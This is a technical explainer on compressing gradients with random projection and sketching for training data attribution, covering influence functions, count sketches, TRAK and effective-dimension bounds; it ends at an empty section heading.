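# Random projections and sketching for training data attribution and activation analysis

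## Why gradients must be compressed, and how random projection does it

Training data attribution is the study of how individual training examples shape what a machine learning model does. Given an output, such as a wrong answer from a language model, an attribution method scores each training example by how far it pushed the model towards or away from that output. Developers use these scores to find mislabelled or poisoned data, and to check whether a model copied an answer or generalised from less direct evidence. In the related field of activation analysis, researchers search and compare the vectors that a model computes internally as it processes text. Both fields need more numbers than anyone can store, so researchers use sketching, which replaces each long vector with a short one, usually through a random linear map, so that comparisons between the short vectors approximate those between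 the long ones.

### From a removed example to a score

Most attribution methods start from the question of how a model's output would change if the model were retrained without one of its training examples. Measuring this directly takes one training run per example. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions from robust statistics into deep learning to estimate the change from the trained model, without retraining.

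Suppose training has found the values of the model's p parameters that minimise the average loss over n examples. At a minimum the average loss is flat, so its gradient, the vector of derivatives with respect to all p parameters, is zero. Now give one example a little extra weight ε. That example's own loss has a gradient g at the current parameters (the per-example gradient), so the reweighted loss slopes there by εg. The minimum has moved, by some small amount Δ. The second derivatives of the loss, which fill a p-by-p matrix H called the Hessian, determine how fast the slope changes as the parameters move. To first order the new minimum satisfies

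HΔ + εg = 0, and therefore Δ = −εH⁻¹g.

Each example has weight 1/n in the average, so removing one means setting ε = −1/n, which shifts the parameters by H⁻¹g/n. The predicted change in a quantity such as the model's loss on a test sentence is then qᵀH⁻¹g/n, where q, the query gradient, is the gradient of that quantity. Researchers usually drop the factor 1/n because it is the same for every example and does not alter the ranking. When q is the gradient of a loss, a positive score means that removing the example would raise the loss, so the example helped.

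Without the matrix in the middle, the score would be a plain inner product, high when both gradients point the same way. The inverse gives more weight to directions where the loss is nearly flat, because a single example can shift the parameters a long way there. In directions where the loss curves steeply, adding or removing one example barely moves the parameters, since any movement would greatly increase the loss on the other training examples. Koh and Liang checked the formula on a logistic regression that classified handwritten digits, with 7,840 parameters and 55,000 training images. They took the 500 images with the largest predicted effect on one misclassified digit and retrained the model without each image in turn. The predicted and actual changes matched closely.

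Neural networks break the assumptions behind the derivation in two places, as Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. Large networks have more parameters than the data can pin down, so in some directions the loss does not curve at all and H has no inverse. Developers also stop training before it reaches a minimum, and there some curvatures may be negative. The usual repair has two parts. It swaps the Hessian for a curvature matrix F, the Gauss-Newton or Fisher matrix, whose eigenvalues (its curvatures along its principal directions) are never negative. Then it adds a positive constant λ to every diagonal entry of F. This addition is damping, and it gives the influence score in its practical form:

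influence score = qᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹g.

Without λ, a direction with curvature 0.0001 would enter the score multiplied by 10,000. With λ = 0.01 the multiplier drops to 99, while a direction with curvature 100 keeps almost the same weight. There is no single correct λ. Koh and Liang used 0.01 for a small convolutional network that had not converged, and found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes for the 100 most influential images. In that experiment they retrained from the finished parameters, which is an easier test than training from scratch. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) sets λ separately for each layer, at a tenth of the layer's average eigenvalue.

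Damping also slightly changes what the influence score estimates. Grosse and colleagues treat the damped score as an estimate for a milder counterfactual, in which the example gains some weight while penalties keep the parameters and outputs close to their values after training. They tested their scores against this counterfactual but left open how well it reflects real training. An influence score is therefore already an approximation, and compression adds more error.

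### The storage problem

For each query, an analyst computes qᵀ(F + λI)⁻¹ once, then takes its inner product with each training gradient. The training gradients do not depend on the query, so computing them once and storing them would save work. Otherwise, the analyst must recompute them for every query, and Grosse and colleagues note that doing so for a full pretraining corpus takes as much compute as the pretraining did.

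Storing full gradients is no better. A gradient has one entry per parameter, and Heo and colleagues put a single gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model at 16 GB at half precision (two bytes per number). A million such gradients would fill 16 petabytes, and a corpus can have far more examples than that. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) searched 365 million passages with a model of that size, and the full gradients would have taken nearly 6 exabytes. Even GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, needs 162 MB per example.

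Besides taking up disk space, full gradients take longer to read back than to compute again, which is why Grosse and colleagues decided not to save them. Reading stored vectors is still the slowest step after compression. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *LoRIF* that loading took about 96% of the query time for one widely used projection method. The curvature matrix is larger than all the gradients together, since it has p² entries, or 6.4 × 10¹⁹ for the 8-billion-parameter model.

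Activations are also hard to store. Each activation vector is only as long as the layer is wide, but a model produces one for every token at every layer, so a large corpus soon yields more than a laboratory can keep.

### Random projection

The simplest remedy is to multiply every gradient g by the same random matrix P, with k rows and p columns, and store the k numbers in Pg. This discards nearly all the information in g, but the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) shows that it can still approximately preserve the distances between gradients. For any n vectors and any tolerance ε between 0 and 1, there is a linear map into k dimensions that changes the squared distance between every pair by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The required k is proportional to log(n)/ε² and does not depend on the original length p. A suitably scaled random matrix is such a map with high probability.

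The standard explicit version of the bound is

k ≥ 4 ln(n) / (ε²/2 − ε³/3).

For a million vectors and 10% distortion, ln(n) is 13.8, the numerator is 55.3, and the denominator is 0.005 − 0.00033, or 0.00467. The result is roughly 11,800 dimensions, whether the original vectors had 8 billion entries or a thousand times as many. At two bytes per number, that is 24 KB per example and 24 GB for the whole million, compared with 16 petabytes for the original 8-billion-entry vectors. Going from a million examples to a billion raises k only to about 17,800, while cutting the distortion to 5% for a million examples raises it to about 45,700.

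Attribution needs inner products, which can be computed from distances. The inner product of u and v equals a quarter of |u + v|² − |u − v|², so it is enough to add the negative of each vector to the list, which requires about 600 more dimensions. The error in the inner product is then at most ε times the product of the two lengths. This bound is weak when the inner product is small. If two gradients of length 1 have an inner product of 0.9, an error of 0.1 does little harm, but if the true value is 0.02, the same error can overwhelm it or reverse its sign. Small values are common because most training examples have very little to do with any given query.

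Two kinds of dense projection matrix P are common. A Gaussian projection draws each entry independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/k. A random-sign, or Rademacher, projection sets each entry independently to +1/√k or −1/√k with equal probability. For either kind, PᵀP equals the identity on average, because each diagonal entry is a sum of k squares that average 1/k apiece, and each off-diagonal entry is a sum of products of independent numbers with mean zero. The inner product of two projected gradients, gᵀPᵀPg′, therefore equals the true value gᵀg′ on average. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) relies on this property. Its score is a sum of gradient inner products over saved training checkpoints, with no inverse matrix.

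The spread around that average shrinks with the square root of k. For two gradients nearly at right angles, the typical error is the product of their lengths divided by √k, or about 0.9% of that product at k = 11,800. The lemma's 10% is far looser because it has to hold for all 500 billion pairs at once. Neither figure automatically applies to the influence score, which has an inverted matrix between the two gradients. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) stress in *A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* that the lemma does not cover this case.

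Dense projection itself requires a lot of storage or computation. For the 8-billion-parameter model and k = 11,800, the matrix P has about 95 trillion entries. A random-sign matrix of that size would fill 12 terabytes even at one bit per entry. A program can regenerate the signs from a seed instead of storing them, but it must still do about 95 trillion additions and subtractions for every training example.

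### A count sketch by hand

A count sketch needs only one addition per coordinate. It randomly assigns each coordinate to one of k buckets, gives it a random sign, and adds the signed values within each bucket. The assignments and signs are the same for every vector. The matrix P then has exactly one non-zero entry in each column, either +1 or −1. *GRASS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) uses this extreme case of a sparse projection for gradients, partly because the gradient of a single example often has many zeros, which require no computation.

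Here are two vectors of six numbers, g and g′, with three buckets, A, B and C.

| Coordinate | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bucket | A | C | B | A | B | C |
| Sign | + | + | − | − | + | − |
| g | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| g′ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 3 |

For g, bucket A receives 3 and −2, which sum to 1. Bucket B receives 0 and −2, which sum to −2, and bucket C receives −1 and −1, which also sum to −2. The sketch of g is therefore (1, −2, −2). The same steps turn g′ into (1, −2, −1). The inner product of the sketches is 1 + 4 + 2 = 7, while the true inner product is 3 − 2 + 0 + 0 + 2 + 3 = 6.

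The extra 1 comes from products of different coordinates that share a bucket. Bucket A contributes (g₁ − g₄)(g′₁ − g′₄), which expands to g₁g′₁ + g₄g′₄ − g₁g′₄ − g₄g′₁. The first two terms belong to the true inner product, and the choice of signs doesn't affect them because each coordinate's sign is multiplied by itself, which gives 1. The last two terms multiply different coordinates and add up to −2. The corresponding terms add up to +2 in bucket B and +1 in bucket C, so the total error is 1.

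A mixture is added when its two coordinates drew the same sign and subtracted when they drew opposite signs. Each case occurs half the time, so the mixtures cancel on average over many draws. In this example, keeping the buckets fixed and trying all eight sign combinations gives estimates of 1, 3, 5, 5, 7, 7, 9 and 11, which average exactly 6.

The estimate is right on average, but an analyst makes only one draw, which can return 1 or 11. Using more buckets reduces this error, because two given coordinates land in the same one of k buckets with probability 1/k, so most mixtures vanish when k is large. For any one pair of vectors, the variance is the same as for a dense random-sign projection with the same k. But a dense projection spreads its errors evenly over draws, whereas a count sketch is accurate on most draws and badly wrong on the few in which two large coordinates collide. A count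 sketch is therefore riskier for a gradient with most of its weight in a handful of entries.

### The uncompressed reference

Measuring what compression loses requires scores from full-length gradients, which in turn require a workable approximation of F. The common choices are K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) and its refinement EK-FAC. In a linear layer, the gradient contributed by one token is the outer product of two much shorter vectors, the layer's input and the gradient of the loss at the layer's output. K-FAC ignores curvature between layers and treats these two vectors as statistically independent. The layer's block of F then becomes the Kronecker product of two small matrices, in which every entry of one multiplies every entry of the other. The first matrix holds the average products of the inputs with one another, and the second holds the same for the output gradients.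 For a GPT-2 layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the full block has about 5.6 trillion entries, while the two factors have 10 million between them. Inverting the block only requires inverting the two factors. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but replaces each eigenvalue with the average squared gradient along that eigenvector, and damping then adds λ. Grosse and colleagues ran EK-FAC on models of up to 52 billion parameters and got accuracy similar to that of an older iterative solver with a small fraction of the computation. The training gradients still had their full length, however, so they had to recompute them for each batch of queries and searched only a fraction of the pretraining corpus.

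### Testing whether a score is right

A convincing test of an attribution method has to involve the model's behaviour. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, call it subjective and unreliable to judge the top-ranked examples by whether they look relevant, because two images may look alike without either having much effect on the model's output for the other. Similarly, for text, Chang and colleagues found that BM25, a classical keyword search, was better than their gradient method at finding passages that state a given fact, while the gradient method was better at finding passages that changed the model's prediction.

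Park and colleagues proposed the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. To compute it, researchers train a model on each of many random subsets of the training data and record each model's output on a query. The attribution method predicts each output by adding up the scores of the examples in that subset. If four examples have scores of 5, 2, −1 and 0, the prediction is 4 for a subset with the first and third and 2 for a subset with the second and fourth, so the model trained on the first subset should give the higher output. The LDS is the Spearman correlation between predictions and outputs, averaged over queries. This correlation compares only their order, so 1 means the predictions and outputs are always in the same order, and 0 means no relation.

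Park and colleagues estimate that computing an LDS requires retraining 100 to 500 models. These models do not depend on the attribution method, so one batch can be used to compare every method. Heo and colleagues reused 100 published retraining results for GPT-2, each from a random half of the training data. Retraining this many models is impractical for full-scale pretraining. The LDS also assumes that the effect of a group of examples is the sum of their separate effects. Because half the data changes at once, a good LDS is weak evidence about the ten top-ranked examples, which may be all an analyst reads.

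Removal tests check the highest-ranked training examples. Heo and colleagues ranked the training passages by their total influence on 50 validation passages, deleted between 50 and 300 of the highest-ranked, fine-tuned GPT-2 again, and measured how much worse it predicted the validation passages. A larger deterioration means a better ranking. With six removal sizes and five random seeds, this takes 30 training runs for each method at each storage budget, and no other method can reuse them, because each ranking deletes different data. The test can also miss the influence of redundant examples. Garima and colleagues point out that deleting one of several near-copies is likely to change nothing, even when the copies together matter a great deal. Deleting hundreds of examples at a time reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, since paraphrases ranked below the cut-off stay in the data.

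Chang and colleagues could not repeatedly retrain an 8-billion-parameter model without selected examples, so they measured the effect of adding examples instead. To compute their tail-patch score, they train the final model for one more step on a single retrieved example and record the change in the probability of the query's target text. They average this change over the top ten examples for each query. With 5,415 queries, the evaluation takes about 54,000 single steps, a tiny amount of compute compared with a pretraining run. But a step taken after training has ended is only indirect evidence of what the example did during training, and the score ignores all examples ranked below the top ten. Scores from different papers may not be comparable either. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses the same name for a different quantity, the change in log-probability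 after one step on the top 128 examples together.

The check of a compression method that takes the least compute compares the compressed ranking with the ranking from full-length gradients under EK-FAC, and it requires no further training. Heo and colleagues did this on models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, with 1,000 candidate examples and 100 queries. They used the Spearman correlation over all candidates and a second measure, NDCG@20, which gives credit for each of the reference's top 20 examples that appears in the compressed top 20, with more credit for higher places. Most of the compute goes into the full gradients, which take up to 62 GB each and are needed for every candidate. To test whether agreement with EK-FAC is a useful measure, they compared it with LDS across 28 configurations on GPT-2. The correlation with LDS was 0.95 for NDCG@20 and 0.84 for the Spearman measure. That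 is good support, but it comes from one small model, and nobody has the retraining results to repeat the comparison at 32 billion parameters. The check also treats the EK-FAC ranking as correct, so where EK-FAC is wrong, a compressed method scores higher for reproducing the error than for avoiding it.

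## Projecting the whole gradient with TRAK

Researchers used random projection to find influential examples in ordinary regressions before they applied it to neural networks. Wojnowicz, Cruz and colleagues (2016) wrote *Influence Sketching* at Cylance, a security company whose models separated malicious files from harmless ones. Software had labelled their 2.3 million training files, often wrongly, and the researchers wanted to know which labels a human expert should check first.

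Wojnowicz and colleagues ranked the files by Cook's distance, a statistic from 1977 that measures how far a regression's weights would move if one sample were removed. It multiplies the squared prediction error by h/(1 − h), where h is the sample's leverage, a measure of how unusual its features are. In a linear regression, h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x, where x holds the sample's features and X has one row per sample. With 98,450 features per file, XᵀX has 9.7 billion entries. They multiplied every file's features by one sparse random matrix, which left 5,000 numbers per file and a matrix of 25 million entries to invert. Leverage depends only on the set of predictions that weighted sums of the features can produce. A random projection to k features roughly preserves that set if k is at least the number of directions in which the data really vary.

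To test the scores, Wojnowicz and colleagues deleted the 230,000 highest-scoring files, about 10% of the data, and retrained the model. Its accuracy on new files fell from 99.47% to 90.24%, whereas deleting the same number of random files lowered it only to 99.45%. Part of the larger drop may be misleading, because the test labels came from the same error-prone software. Scores from two independent random matrices had a correlation of 0.9995, so the choice of matrix hardly mattered, though this check can't detect an error common to both. The model was a regression with a penalty on large weights. The derivation ignores this penalty, and they warned that the omission could badly distort the scores. They left neural networks to future work.

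In 2020 Garima and colleagues used random projections to store neural network gradients for TracIn, their checkpoint-based method. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million labelled photographs, they used only the gradients of the network's last layer and reduced each to a vector of 1,472 numbers. TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel) projects the gradient of the whole network and restores the inverse matrix that TracIn leaves out.

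### From a network to a regression in k dimensions

Park and colleagues begin with logistic regression, where statisticians have long had a good estimate of the effect of removing one example. They compute it by taking one step of Newton's method from the trained weights on the remaining data. Removing one example changes the matrix in that step by a single outer product, so the estimate has a closed form.

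A neural network can be approximated by such a regression near its trained parameters. Let c be the probability that the network gives to the correct class, and define its output as f = log(c/(1 − c)). The standard classification loss, −log c, then equals log(1 + e⁻ᶠ), which is the loss of a two-class logistic regression, however many classes the network distinguishes. TRAK next replaces f with its tangent at the trained parameters θ*:

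f(θ) ≈ f(θ*) + aᵀ(θ − θ*),

where a is the gradient of f for the example in question. The output is now linear in the parameters, so fitting the linearised network is a logistic regression with a as the input. But that regression still has p weights, one for each parameter of the network.

TRAK therefore multiplies every gradient by the same Gaussian matrix P, which turns aᵢ, the gradient for training example i, into a sketch φᵢ = Paᵢ of k numbers. Park and colleagues justify this step by considering how gradient descent would train the linearised model. Its outputs change only through inner products between gradients, so a projection that approximately preserves those inner products also approximately preserves the training. With q as the gradient of f on the query, the score of example i is

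scoreᵢ = (Pq)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ(1 − cᵢ),

where Φ is the n-by-k matrix that has the training sketches as its rows. A positive score means that training on the example raises the query's output.

The matrix ΦᵀΦ replaces the curvature matrix, and its inverse reduces the weight of directions that many training gradients share. Suppose k is 2, three training examples have the sketches (2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the query has the sketch (1, 1). The training sketches' plain inner products with the query are 2, 2 and 1. ΦᵀΦ is diagonal with entries 8 and 1, so applying its inverse changes the scores to 0.25, 0.25 and 1. The third example now scores highest because no other training sketch has a component in its direction.

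The last factor, 1 − cᵢ, is the prediction error. The gradient of the loss is −(1 − cᵢ)aᵢ, so an example that the network already classifies correctly with high confidence has little effect on the parameters. If the network assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 to the correct classes of the three examples, their final scores are 0.025, 0.125 and 0.1, and the second example now ranks first.

The exact regression formula has two more factors, which Park and colleagues dropped. One is a denominator containing the leverage, which made no difference to accuracy in their tests. The other weights each example inside ΦᵀΦ by cᵢ(1 − cᵢ). Restoring this weighting lowered the linear datamodeling score (LDS) from 0.499 to 0.403 in their test on CIFAR-2, the cat and dog images from CIFAR-10, though they describe its effect as small. Theory supports the weighting, so TRAK's final formula came partly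 from trial and error.

Apart from these omissions, TRAK's score for one model is the influence score with a Gauss-Newton matrix, compressed gradients and no damping. Without projection, a network with more parameters than training examples would need damping to make the matrix invertible. With gradients projected to k dimensions and k below n, ΦᵀΦ is normally invertible without damping.

Training the same network twice with different random seeds can give noticeably different models, and no training example accounts for the difference. TRAK therefore trains M models, each on a random subset of the data, uses a new P for each model, and averages over them. It averages the prediction errors separately from the rest of the formula and then multiplies the two averages. On CIFAR-2 this gave an LDS of 0.499, against 0.416 for averaging the finished scores. Random subsets also help with duplicates,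 since a subset may contain only one of two near-copies. For tasks with many classes, TRAK finally moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount and sets the smallest to zero, on the assumption that only a few examples matter to any query.

### Results on images and text

Park and colleagues tested TRAK on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and QNLI, a task in which a language model decides whether a sentence answers a question. For the LDS, they drew 100 random halves of each training set and trained five models on each half, averaging over the five to reduce noise from random seeds. They mainly compared TRAK with datamodels, a method that trains thousands of networks on random subsets of the training data and fits a regression to predict the output from which examples were included.

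| | CIFAR-10 | QNLI | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-9 | BERT-base | ResNet-18 |
| TRAK, projection dimension k | 20,000 | 4,000 | 15,000 |
| TRAK, models trained | 20 | 10 | 100 |
| TRAK, minutes on one GPU | 20 | 640 | 2,920 |
| TRAK, LDS | 0.271 | 0.416 | 0.188 |
| Datamodels, models trained | 5,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Datamodels, minutes on one GPU | 2,500 | 176,000 | 525,000 |
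| Datamodels, LDS | 0.199 | 0.344 | 0.145 |
| TracIn, LDS | 0.056 | 0.077 | 0.008 |
| Influence functions, LDS | 0.037 | 0.114 | 0.037 |

Park and colleagues report that TRAK is 100 to 1,000 times faster than methods of comparable accuracy. In the table, it is 125, 275 and 180 times faster than datamodels and has a higher LDS in all three cases. Nearly all of the speedup comes from training fewer networks, and datamodels can reach a higher LDS than TRAK when enough networks are trained. The comparison with influence functions is less informative because that baseline used only the last layer's gradients. Using more layers made its solver diverge or run out of memory. The experiments did not include EK-FAC.

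They also ran a deletion test on a language model with 300 million parameters, fine-tuned on about 1.5 million short encyclopedia abstracts. For each of 50 facts the model had learned from the abstracts, they removed the 500 abstracts with the highest TRAK scores and fine-tuned again. Accuracy on those facts fell by 34 percentage points. Removing either the abstracts that state the facts or the closest matches from a keyword search had less than half that effect. Keyword search was still much better than TRAK at finding the abstracts that state each fact, and Chang and colleagues later reported the same pattern.

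A good LDS still leaves much uncertainty about individual examples. Park and colleagues compared TRAK's scores on CIFAR-10 with those from datamodels, including only training examples to which datamodels gave nonzero weight. The rank correlation was 0.26 when TRAK used 100 models and 0.19 when it used 20. It was close to zero for TracIn and influence functions.

### What averaging adds and what projection adds

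TRAK's accuracy depends heavily on the number of models. On CIFAR-2 its LDS was 0.096 with one model, 0.203 with five and 0.516 with 100. The single-model figure is the relevant one for large language models, since nobody trains 100 copies of them for attribution.

Projection lets TRAK use the whole gradient together with an inverse matrix, and removing either lowers the LDS. When Park and colleagues removed the inverse on CIFAR-2, the LDS fell from 0.499 to 0.056, no better than TracIn. When they kept the inverse and all 100 models but used only the network's last-layer features, the LDS fell from 0.516 to 0.198 on CIFAR-2 and from 0.589 to 0.195 on QNLI.

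The two contributions are hard to separate completely. Each model has its own P, so averaging over models also averages out some projection error, and none of the ablations redraws P while keeping the model fixed. How the averaging is done also matters. Merging the models' gradient inner products before computing one set of scores gave an LDS of only 0.120 on CIFAR-2.

Averaging over models keeps much of its benefit with less training. On CIFAR-10, 100 checkpoints from five training runs gave an LDS of 0.329, compared with 0.355 for 100 separate runs. In a test with a smaller k, stopping each run after 15 epochs instead of 25 lowered the LDS from 0.308 to 0.293. In *Efficient Ensembles Improve Training Data Attribution* (2024), an ensemble of one fully trained music model and three LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, roughly matched the LDS of five fully trained models and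 took 78.4% less time to train.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) analyses the error that each step of the derivation introduces. The formula for removing an example adds very little error. Linearising the network can add an error as large as the score itself, although strong influences still stand out from weak ones. Projection can make the two indistinguishable if k is too small.

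Projection shrinks strong scores more than weak ones. If we ignore the prediction error, the scores of all training examples on themselves add up to exactly k with projection and p without it. Projection therefore divides the typical score of an example on itself by p/k. Tong and colleagues show that it divides scores between unrelated examples by only about the square root of p/k. When p is 100 times k, the strong scores become 100 times smaller and the weak ones only 10 times smaller.

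They measured this on a classifier with 200 parameters by dividing the 5th percentile of examples' scores on themselves by the 95th percentile of scores between unrelated examples. The ratio was 1.66 for the true influences and 1.49 after linearisation. It fell to 1.11 when k was half of p. When k was a tenth of p, the ratio was 0.42, meaning that many unrelated examples outscored truly influential ones.

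It is unclear how far this carries over to large networks. The theorems assume fewer parameters than training examples, but Park and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base, which has about 110 million parameters, on 50,000 examples. Their k of 4,000 was less than 0.01% of p, yet TRAK reached an LDS of 0.416. The analysis does give a reason to trust TRAK more for identifying a group of influential examples than for ranking them exactly.

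### The cost of a dense matrix, and a puzzle about k

TRAK multiplies the gradient of every training example by a k-by-p matrix, for every model in the ensemble. For a model with 300 million parameters and k = 1,024, that takes 307 billion multiplications per gradient. Park and colleagues wrote GPU code that generates the matrix entries as needed, which made projection over 200 times faster than building the matrix in blocks, but the number of multiplications is the same. Later methods reduce this number by using structured or sparse matrices, or by projecting smaller pieces of the gradient.

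Storing the sketches for ImageNet at k = 15,000 would also take about 38 GB per model at two bytes per number, or 3.8 TB for all 100 models.

These demands are one reason to keep k small. Another is that a larger k can lower the LDS, even though it preserves inner products more accurately. Park and colleagues varied k up to 8,000 on CIFAR-2 and found that the LDS rose to a peak and then fell. The peak came at a larger k when they averaged over more models. They suggested that a small k acts as regularisation, and that this benefit competes with the loss of accuracy in the inner products, but they did not test this. TRAK has no explicit damping, and Hu and colleagues have since shown that damping changes how large k needs to be.

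## Why a larger projection can give worse attributions

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma cannot explain why TRAK became less accurate at large k, because the lemma is only about distances between vectors. An influence score also contains an inverted curvature matrix, and projection changes that matrix along with the gradients. The projected score is

(Pq)ᵀ(PFPᵀ + λI)⁻¹Pg.

The projection's accuracy depends on k, the eigenvalues of F and the damping λ, and a value of k that works well at one λ can fail at another.

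### Keeping distances does not keep influence

In a model with two parameters and F = diag(1, 0.01), the loss curves 100 times more sharply along the first parameter than along the second. Without damping, the gradient u = (1, 0) has a self-influence (its score on itself) of 1, the gradient v = (0, 1) has a self-influence of 1/0.01 = 100, and the score between them is 0.

Projecting to one dimension with P = (1, 1) adds the two coordinates. Both u and v become 1, so each keeps its length. The curvature matrix becomes 1 + 0.01 = 1.01, and every score becomes 1/1.01, or about 0.99. That is nearly right for u, but v has lost 99% of its self-influence, and the two unrelated gradients now have a score of about 0.99 with each other. This happened because the projection added the steep and flat curvatures before the inversion, and the steep one dominated the sum.

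This map sends u and v to the same point, so it doesn't preserve the distance between them as the lemma promises. But scores can be badly wrong even when distances are nearly preserved. Suppose that a million training gradients all have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another, and that F is the average of their outer products ggᵀ. F then has an eigenvalue of one millionth along each gradient, so each gradient has an undamped self-influence of one million. A Gaussian projection to 11,800 dimensions preserves all the distances to within about 10%. However, undamped projected self-influences always average k when k is below the rank of F, so here the average is exactly 11,800, which is about 85 times too small.

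A projection can also preserve influence without preserving distances. With P = diag(1, 10), v becomes (0, 10), ten times its original length. The second entry of the curvature matrix grows from 0.01 to 1. The self-influence of v is then 10²/1 = 100, the same as before the projection, because the inverse of the curvature matrix cancels the stretching.

### Without damping, k must reach the rank of F

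Hu and colleagues turn this observation into a theorem about gradients in the range of F, the set of vectors that F can produce. When F is the average of the training gradients' outer products, its range contains every training gradient and every weighted sum of them. The theorem states that an undamped projection preserves all scores within the range if and only if P never sends two different vectors in the range to the same point. If P sends two of them to the same point, it sends their difference to zero. That difference then has a positive true self-influence but a projected self-influence of zero, so no percentage bound on the error can hold for all gradients.

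A projection can keep all the vectors distinct only if k is at least the rank of F, which is the number of independent directions in F. A Gaussian matrix of that size keeps them distinct with probability one. In a network with more parameters than training examples, the rank is usually close to the number of examples, n, so an exact undamped sketch for a million examples needs about a million dimensions per example.

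TRAK did fairly well on QNLI with far fewer dimensions than that. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers every possible combination of gradients, because a useful ranking requires much less. Tong and colleagues analysed a setting with fewer parameters than examples, where telling strong influences from weak ones requires k to be much larger than p/‖β‖², and β is the parameter vector that generated the data. If ‖β‖² is 100, k should be well above 1% of p, whereas exact preservation would normally take all p dimensions.

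### With damping, k depends on the effective dimension

Damping limits how much any flat direction can contribute, so a sketch no longer has to keep all of them. Hu and colleagues measure what remains with the effective dimension. If F has eigenvalues μ₁, μ₂ and so on, it is

d(λ) = Σ μⱼ/(μⱼ + λ).

A direction with curvature 100λ adds 0.99 to the sum, one with curvature λ adds 0.5, and one with curvature λ/100 adds about 0.01. The sum never exceeds the rank.

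For example, suppose the eigenvalues are 1/j² for j from 1 to 1,000, so the rank is 1,000. At λ = 0.01, the tenth eigenvalue equals λ, so that direction contributes 0.5 to the sum. The hundredth direction contributes about 0.01, and the sum is about 15. At λ = 0.0001, the hundredth direction contributes 0.5, and the sum is about 147.

The main theorem applies to random matrices with independent rows, such as Gaussian and random-sign projections. It guarantees that if k is at least a constant times

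(d(λ) + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every projected score within the range of F differs from the damped full-length score by at most

ε √(gᵀF⁻¹g) √(qᵀF⁻¹q).

The two square roots contain the undamped self-influences of the training gradient and the query. Neither p nor n appears in the required k. If we ignore the constant and the logarithm, reaching ε = 0.1 in the example takes about 1,500 dimensions at λ = 0.01 and 14,700 at λ = 0.0001. Both are larger than the rank of 1,000, so an analyst who knew the eigenvectors could store 1,000 exact coordinates per example instead. The theorem helps when the rank is in the hundreds of thousands and the effective dimension is in the tens or hundreds.

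The error limit allows more error than it appears to, because it is a fraction of undamped self-influence. In the two-parameter example, for instance, P gives u and v the same sketch, so all three projected scores are equal.

| λ | True score, u with itself | True score, v with itself | True score, u with v | All three after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 50 | 0 | 0.98 |
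| 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.50 |

At λ = 1 the projection still halves the damped self-influence of v, from 0.99 to 0.50. But the error in the theorem is relative to the undamped self-influence of v, which is 100, so this change is an error of only 0.5%. The damped self-influence can therefore have a large relative error in flat directions even when ε is small.

### Why the effective dimension is the right quantity

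The proof begins by writing the gradients as g = F^½y and q = F^½z, which is possible for any vector in the range. The squared length of y is then the undamped self-influence of g. With this substitution the two scores become

full length: zᵀF(F + λI)⁻¹y

projected: zᵀG(G + λI)⁻¹y, where G = F^½PᵀPF^½.

The only difference is that G replaces F. The matrix PᵀP is an average of k independent random matrices, one for each row of P, and each has the identity as its expected value. G is therefore an estimate of F from k random samples, much like a covariance matrix estimated from k observations.

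Estimating F itself to a fixed percentage in every direction would take a number of samples proportional to its rank. Hu and colleagues avoid this by first multiplying both sides by (F + λI)^(−½). A direction with eigenvalue μ then has size μ/(μ + λ), which is never above 1, and the sizes add up to d(λ). A standard bound for covariance estimates shows that about d(λ)/ε² samples keep the error in this rescaled matrix below ε/2 in every direction. Reversing the rescaling gives

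(1 − ε/2)(F + λI) ≤ G + λI ≤ (1 + ε/2)(F + λI),

where the inequalities hold in every direction. In a direction much flatter than λ, G may be a very poor estimate of F, but λ makes up nearly all of both sums, so the poor estimate does little harm.

The last step uses the identity F(F + λI)⁻¹ = I − λ(F + λI)⁻¹, which also holds for G. The difference between the two scores therefore comes from λ times the difference between the two inverses. The inequalities limit the difference between the inverses to ε/λ, so the λ cancels and the error is at most ε times the product of the lengths of y and z.

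Hu and colleagues also prove that no general guarantee for Gaussian projections can improve on d(λ)/ε². They construct a matrix F with h eigenvalues equal to λ and the rest tiny or zero, so its effective dimension is close to h/2. If a gradient's y has length 1 and lies in the h directions with eigenvalue λ, its true damped self-influence is exactly ½. The projection replaces the identity matrix on those directions with an estimate from k Gaussian samples. With probability at least 3/80, that estimate is wrong by at least ½√(h/k) in some direction, and the score of a gradient pointing that way has an error of the same order. If k is below h/ε², the score's error exceeds ε/32 with probability at least 1/32. The proof chooses an unfavourable F and, after drawing P, the worst gradient for that P, so ordinary gradients may have smaller errors, though this is not guaranteed.

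The upper bound also extends to projections that compress a layer's inputs and output gradients separately, but these need more dimensions for the same accuracy. The theory does not cover EK-FAC because its eigenvalue correction breaks the structure the proof relies on.

### Leakage from unfamiliar queries

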